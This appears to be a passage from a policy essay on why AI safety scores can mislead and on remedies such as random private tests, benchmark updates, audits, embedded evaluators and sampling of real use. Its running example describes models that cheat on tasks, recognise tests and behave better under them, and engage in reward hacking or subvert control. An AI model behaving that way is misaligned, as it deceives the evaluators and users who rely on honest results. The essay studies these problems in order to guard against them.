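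In the neglect history, liability depends on what the team had reason to know. A team that had received repeated complaints about cheating outside the tested scenarios could hardly call a sweeping claim reasonable. If it had received no such warnings and had made some ordinary checks, it might have a good defence.

In the narrow-improvement history, the developer is telling the truth if it reports that its model cheated in 1% of runs on a named test. If it also describes what the test covers, the report is hard to call misleading. Even a broader claim, that the model now rarely cheats, would probably be exempt if the team believed it and had checked it as carefully as a competent developer would. But the model cheats in 7.3% of real use, so customers who expected 1% get about seven times as much cheating, usually without anyone having broken a rule.

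Once the team discovers the limit, it can no longer repeat the broader claim in good faith. But the false-statement rule in SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct an earlier statement that was reasonable when made, so a customer who read the original claim may never learn that it was wrong.

Courts may also struggle to decide what was reasonable. If a court judged Anthropic's mistaken assurance of February 2026 under SB 53, the evidence against the company would include Redwood Research's estimate that a few hours' work would have uncovered the larger error. Anthropic could reply that the problem was new and that it had no reason to suspect that part of its system.

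### Eight deliberate cases among 26 accused

A penalty for deliberate deception is only as fair as the method for identifying it. Suppose that 100 developers have an indicator gap and that 10 of them created it deliberately. An investigator looks for traces of intent, such as results a developer left out without a good reason. The method catches 80% of the deliberate cases (8 developers) and wrongly accuses 20% of the other developers (18 developers).

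| | Accused | Not accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not deliberate | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 developers accused, only 8, or 31%, acted deliberately. The method classifies 80% of each group correctly, but most of the accusations are false because honest developers far outnumber deliberate manipulators. US civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and on this evidence alone the claim against each accused developer is probably false.

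The share of accusations that are correct depends heavily on how common deliberate manipulation is, which nobody knows. If one developer in 100 had acted deliberately, about 4% of accusations would be correct, compared with 80% if half had.

If better evidence meant that the investigator wrongly accused only 5% of the honest developers, 64% of the accusations would be correct. The investigator could also reach 64% by adding a second method with the original error rates and accusing only developers that failed both, but this would catch just 6.4 of the 10 deliberate cases on average. The two methods would also have to make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same incomplete logs. It would be more sensible to treat the 26 companies as candidates for investigation and ask for their internal documents.

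Large fines make the errors more costly. If every accused developer paid $1 million, a deliberate manipulator would pay $800,000 on average and an honest developer $200,000. Raising the fine to $10 million would deter manipulators more but also raise the honest developer's average cost to $2 million. A regulator that wants severe penalties for deliberate deception therefore needs strong evidence of intent.

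Strict liability, which holds a developer responsible regardless of its intent or how careful it was, avoids this problem because the regulator only has to prove the gap. But the regulator would then fine all 100 developers, including 90 that did not mean to mislead anyone. Developers could avoid future fines by making their models safer or by claiming less, both of which would help customers. They could also stop publishing safety scores, which would leave outsiders with less information.

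That objection is weaker if the developer only has to correct its claim, because a correction costs an honest developer far less than a large fine. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify for requiring corrections than for imposing punishment.

A negligence rule falls between the two. The regulator would have to prove that the developer's checks fell below a reasonable standard, but not that anyone planned to deceive. Records of what the developer tested and which warnings it received can provide much of the evidence. A standard is hard to agree on when testing methods change every few months, and one based on common practice would excuse developers for skipping a check that the whole industry neglects.

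### Penalties and disclosure

Any penalty can also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. Suppose a developer finds that it carelessly published an inflated score, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering this if it stays silent. If the fine is $1 million either way, disclosing the error costs $1 million and staying silent costs $200,000 on average. Conscience and reputation aside, the developer would disclose the error only if the fine for a concealed error were more than five times the fine for a disclosed one.

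SB 53's cap limits how far California can widen that difference. If concealment counts as one violation and brings the maximum fine of $1 million, the fine for disclosure would have to be below $200,000. The attorney general could seek that little, because the law ties the penalty to the violation's severity. A company that repeats a claim it knows to be false might also commit several violations, though SB 53 does not define how to count them. The EU's higher maximum gives the Commission more room to be lenient with companies that come forward.

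In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an influential approach called the enforcement pyramid, in which regulators normally begin with persuasion and move up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. If a company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. The threat of severe sanctions is supposed to make persuasion work. Like just culture, this approach reserves the harshest responses for the worst conduct, but it relies more on how a company responds after someone finds the problem.

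This can also make proof easier. Suppose a regulator privately tells all 100 developers about their gaps and gives them a month to correct their claims and start fixing the problem. If 81 of the 90 honest developers comply but only 4 of the 10 deliberate manipulators do, 15 developers remain, 6 of them manipulators. Using the same method, the investigator would then accuse an average of 4.8 manipulators and 1.8 honest developers. About 73% of the accusations would be correct, up from 31%, provided that the method works as well on this smaller group.

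The drawback is that 4 of the 10 manipulators only have to make a correction. A cynical developer could mislead people until the first warning and then apologise, so a regulator with direct evidence of deliberate deception should be able to go straight to a serious penalty. The pyramid also works best when the same companies and regulators deal with each other repeatedly and mistakes can be reversed. If a misleading score leads someone to trust a model with something dangerous, the first failure could do irreversible harm.

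The EU's arrangements resemble such a pyramid. Wilson Sonsini reports that the EU AI Office, which acts for the Commission, prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these fail. It can then demand documents, get access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, and in serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw a model. SB 53 gives California fewer intermediate steps. New York adds an intermediate step by setting a higher penalty for repeated violations, and its new oversight office will be able to make rules.

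All these approaches depend on someone detecting the gap. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that under SB 53, California trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They argue that the state still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models.

A voluntary US accord may replace some of the checks that California's legislators removed from SB 53. The companies that signed it must hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If the auditors can examine internal tests, they could find gaps that people without that access would miss, and a company could correct its claims before anyone had to prove what it intended. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, regulators can do little if an audit is superficial.

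## Designing indicators that hold up with or without intent

A regulator can fine a developer that lies about its safety score, but a fine doesn't help when a team sincerely worked on the wrong things. People who design an indicator usually can't know in advance which problem they will face. They can check whether each remedy works when staff tuned a model to recognise the test (recognition), when a team neglected whatever the test left out (neglect), and when a real improvement didn't extend beyond what the test measures (narrow improvement).

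### Secrecy, chance, variety and late choices

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses four strategies for making a measure harder to exploit: keeping it secret, randomising it, using several measures, and choosing part of it after the fact.

People can't aim at a measure they don't know about, so if they understand the goal behind it, their best plan is to pursue that goal. But people gradually work out what is being measured by seeing what earns rewards, and insiders may leak the details, especially if their own bosses judge them by the results. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best if evaluators use each one once and then change it, as schools do with exams. Secrecy is also hard to keep when an AI model runs only on its developer's servers, because testers normally have to send their tasks there, where the developer could record them. Even if the questions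 stay secret and staff can't tune the model to them, the model may still detect that a situation looks artificial.

With randomisation, developers may know everything that could count towards the score but not what will count this time, so they gain less from exploiting any one part. However, random weights match the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may find the result unfair. Testers can reduce the unfairness by giving every model in a round the same randomly drawn tasks.

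Using several measures helps most against neglect of what isn't measured. As Manheim points out, if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, then science, art and physical education don't count towards it, and even a rough measure of them eases the pressure to drop them. In the earlier example of a team that divides its effort between short tasks and long projects, adding long projects to the score at half the weight of short tasks would cut the loss in total quality from 5% to 1%. But extra measures add little if the same trick works on all of them, and a model that can recognise one test may also recognise the others.

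Evaluators can choose part of the measure after all the results are in, for example by setting the weights then or dropping a measure that someone has evidently gamed. Developers who know this could happen have less reason to game any single measure. However, evaluators could use the choice to favour a friend or justify a decision they had already made, and developers get their feedback late. Manheim suggests leaving only some details open and giving the choice to someone with no stake in it.

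Manheim also considers weakening the incentive by rewarding everyone who reaches a set standard instead of rewarding every extra point. This gives people less reason to chase a higher score, but limits can create their own problems, as when the ambulance services altered response times around an eight-minute limit.

All of these strategies are easier to apply when designers know what they want to measure, but they often don't know which important tasks their test leaves out.

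### What a random test can reward

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Strategic Evaluation*. In their setup, an evaluator wants AI models to do well on all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by importance, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score the tasks, the developer builds whichever model it expects to score best, and the evaluator then runs the test.

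If an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing directly from working on tasks outside it, because they don't affect the score. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society. Their proof uses a case in which a missing task matters more than the whole list, and some lower-scoring model excels at it. This is a worst-case result, and a published list could still work well if work on its tasks also improved performance on the others.

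Suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks private and announces that it will draw one task from the list at random. The developer's best plan is to do well on every task it thinks might come up, giving more attention to the more likely ones. The tasks it prepares for may include some that the evaluator has never thought of.

In the earlier example, the team has 10 units of effort, quality in each kind of work is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the team now cares only about its score. If the published test covers only short tasks, the team spends all 10 units on them, and total quality is 29% below the best possible. If the team instead expects a single private task and thinks there is a 40% chance that it will be a long project, it spends about 3.1 units on long projects, and total quality is only 2% below the best possible. This is true even if the evaluator has no long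 projects on its list.

The result depends on how closely the developer's beliefs about the draw match what matters to society. Truong and colleagues measure the mismatch, D, by taking the difference between each task's true importance and the probability the developer gives it, adding up these differences and halving the total. They prove that

loss to society ≤ 4 × B × D,

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. If short tasks and long projects matter equally but the team expects them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, D is 0.1. B is 3.16 in this example, so the formula allows average quality to fall short by up to 1.26. The actual shortfall is 0.04, so the guarantee is very loose.

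The mechanism works partly because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. A developer that learns how little the evaluator knows can neglect everything else without penalty. A random draw also can't encourage work on a task that neither the evaluator nor the developer has thought of.

### What each round gives away

If a model's scores on different tasks typically differ from its average by 30 points, a one-task test is typically off by 30 points, a 10-task test by about 9.5 and a 100-task test by about 3. Evaluators therefore need many tasks per round to rank models reliably, but the more tasks they reveal, the more developers learn about what evaluators tend to ask.

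Truong and colleagues calculate how this leakage adds up. They assume that the developer knows all F tasks that matter and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance. After seeing m tasks, it gives a weight of m/(m + F) to the pattern of past tests and the remaining weight to its original beliefs. If the evaluator never asks about long projects, the developer gradually stops expecting them. The loss to society is then at most

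4Bm/(m + F).

The table shows this bound for 1,000 tasks, with 10 revealed in each round.

| Round | Tasks revealed | Weight on past tests | Largest loss the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.04B |
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 0.36B |
| 20 | 200 | 17% | 0.67B |
| 33 | 330 | 25% | 0.99B |
| 34 | 340 | 25% | 1.01B |

No loss can exceed B, the largest possible difference in score on any task, so the bound guarantees nothing once 4m/(m + F) reaches 1. This happens when m is a third of F. With 1,000 tasks, that takes 34 rounds, or about eight months for a weekly leaderboard. Revealing one task a week would extend this to more than six years, but each week's score would be very noisy.

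The harm can be small even when the bound is uninformative. The constant of 4 is also higher than it needs to be. Misjudging a task's importance by some amount can harm society by at most that amount times B, and the developer's misjudgements add up to 2D, so a constant of 2 is enough. The guarantee would then last until the evaluator had revealed as many tasks as there are in total, which takes 100 rounds in this example.

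### Adding the tasks that the test missed

Leakage is harmful because past tests are a biased guide to what matters. The bias shrinks if the evaluator keeps finding important tasks it had missed and adding them to the test. Developers can still learn what the test tends to contain, but preparing for it increasingly means working on what society needs.

In Truong and colleagues' version, the evaluator finds a gap in each round and shifts a fixed share of the test towards tasks near it. User complaints could reveal the gaps, because people are more likely to complain about worse failures. If the evaluator shifts 10% of the test each round, only about 12% of the original mismatch remains after 20 rounds, plus some error that the corrections introduce. The developer's older knowledge of the test also becomes outdated. If the developer learns 10 tasks a round, its useful knowledge levels off at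 the equivalent of about 100 tasks instead of continuing to grow.

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They described each question as a mix of eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, which used four of the skills. The developer had limited capacity to divide among all eight.

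In a single round, publishing a fixed test left the outcome well short of the best possible, no matter how many tasks it contained. With a random private test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible outcome.

They then ran the simulation for 200 rounds. Without updates to the test, the loss to society kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the test each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. Revealing many tasks and updating slowly was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this by default.

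All these losses were small, at most about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 400 tasks and 32 revealed per round, the bound is uninformative from the fifth round onwards, so it greatly overstated the harm here. The simulation supports the predicted direction of the effects, but it can't show how large they would be with real developers.

The developer in this model wants the highest score it can get, but it can raise its score on a task only by getting better at the task. It can't cheat by stealing the private list, misreporting results or training a model to behave well only under test. The theory therefore explains how to prevent neglect, whether the team is cynical about the score or has sincerely come to equate it with safety. Adding missed tasks is the useful step against narrow improvement, because a team that already meant to make its model safe everywhere needs to find out where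 it failed.

### Who keeps the benchmarks up to date?

Few benchmarks get regular updates of this kind. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers knew that test questions leak into training data and that scores bunch together near the top, but only one regularly updated a benchmark. That developer gives each dataset an estimated expiry date because they consider a question valid only until someone shares it. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none.

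The developers' reasons were mainly practical. Updates take time and money, and new data can be hard to get. The developers also often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had planned to keep improving a benchmark but lost the incentive after hearing too little about who had adopted it.

Participants who worked in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They relied on internal methods that they adapted constantly, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback. The companies thus have much of the information that would show what public tests miss, but the people who write those tests have little of it. Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could collect information on how people use benchmarks and pass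 it on. The researchers also want shared rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

Five people, mostly from the researchers' own networks, can't represent a field, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health and bias more than the behaviour of AI agents. But Truong and colleagues describe a similar shortage of updates. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Correcting benchmarks faster would require someone to pay for maintenance as well as new tests.

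### Verification and inside access

Better tests do little against a developer that reports false results or hides bad ones. To catch this, someone has to compare the developer's reports with its records. This check doesn't help when the reports are true but the test is too narrow.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that do more than check figures. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, protect those criteria against gaming, and examine how the whole company manages risk, including from models it uses only internally. An audit's conclusions would lapse when its assumptions stopped holding, for instance after a major change to a model. To keep auditors independent, they recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The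 public might see only a summary or a redacted report, but the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

Some developers have since given outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR staff publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

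In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which makes it harder for Anthropic to use redactions to hide a problem. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

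Redaction doesn't always matter so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether OpenAI's models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo Research is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers should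 be able to learn what it could not examine.

Critics welcomed the access but found it too limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

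This kind of access can expose deliberate manipulation, because insiders may see training records and talk to staff, and it can also catch unintended problems. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is spending six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. The review could find that an honestly reported test is too narrow, but that finding will help only if OpenAI then widens the test.

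The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss dangers that arise while the company is training the model or using it internally. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it offers embedded evaluations, but the argument is sound, since a test at the end can't reveal harm that a model did inside the company months before.

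Having outside assessors on site could itself become a target. If an index gave full marks to any developer that had them, a six-week review of one topic would score as high as a year of wide access. A better index would grade what the assessors could examine, whether they could choose their own questions, and how much they could publish.

### Sampling real use

An auditor could address all three causes by drawing tasks at random from the records of what people asked a model to do, then checking how it behaved. The model would have been doing ordinary work, so it would have had no test to recognise. The sample would also include the work that a neglectful team ignored and the situations that a narrow improvement did not cover.

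In the running example, a model with a narrow improvement cheats in 1% of test runs and 7.3% of real tasks. An auditor who checked 1,000 real tasks would find about 73 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5.7% to 8.9%. That sample is enough to show that the test score is misleading, but not that the model has improved on its predecessor's 8%.

The auditor must draw the sample, because a dishonest developer could leave out the embarrassing cases. Checking real work also intrudes on users' privacy, and graders will miss some cheating when they don't know what the right result looks like. Sampling is nearly useless for rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including a case, so testers still need artificial situations for such dangers.

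### The price of robustness

A secret test is harder to contest because neither a developer with a bad score nor an outsider can check whether the questions were fair or the grader made mistakes. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. Testers could publish tasks after retiring them, or let an independent reviewer see the current ones. Publishing retired tasks gives developers some information about future tests, but this matters less if the tests keep changing.

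Changing a test makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's, which is why school tests repeat some questions. AI testers can instead run last year's model on this year's tasks, provided that the developer keeps it available. This costs more, but it allows a fair comparison without reusing old questions.

Expert judgement can account for things a fixed formula leaves out, but experts often disagree. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists still struggled to agree on what counted as harm in mental health after training sessions, long discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another developer thought benchmarks should represent such disagreement, because people in different places have different ideas of safety. The AI Safety Index lets each expert choose how to weight its indicators, so part of the difference between two companies'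 grades may come from who graded them. Averaging the scores of seven independent reviewers reduces random error to about 38% of a single reviewer's, but does not correct for anything they all overlook.

The table sets the main remedies against the three causes.

| Remedy | Recognition | Neglect | Narrow improvement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the test secret and replace it after use | Stops tuning to known questions, but the model may still recognise a test | Helps if the developer expects a broad test | Reveals the limit if the new test reaches beyond it | Scores are hard to contest |
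| Draw private tasks at random | Helps little if the model recognises tests in general | Helps while the developer can't predict the draw | Reveals the limit only if the pool reaches beyond it | Noisy scores |
| Use several measures | Helps if no single trick beats them all | Helps with whatever the extra measures cover | Reveals the limit if one measure lies beyond it | More tests to build and maintain |
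| Set weights afterwards | Lets testers drop a measure that someone gamed | Discourages working on one measure alone | Helps little | Discretion and late feedback |
| Keep adding missed tasks | Helps little if the model recognises the new tasks as tests | Rewards work on what the test used to omit | Reveals the limit and gives a reason to fix it | Harder comparisons over time |
| Verify the company's reports | Helps if the records show how staff tuned the model | No help if the reports are true | No help if the reports are true | Access to confidential records |
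| Give outsiders inside access | Helps if they can see training records and question staff | Helps if they can examine what the tests omit | Helps if they can run tests of their own | Redactions leave readers relying on trust |
| Sample real use | Reveals the gap | Reveals the gap | Reveals the gap | Loss of privacy, and rare disasters go unseen |
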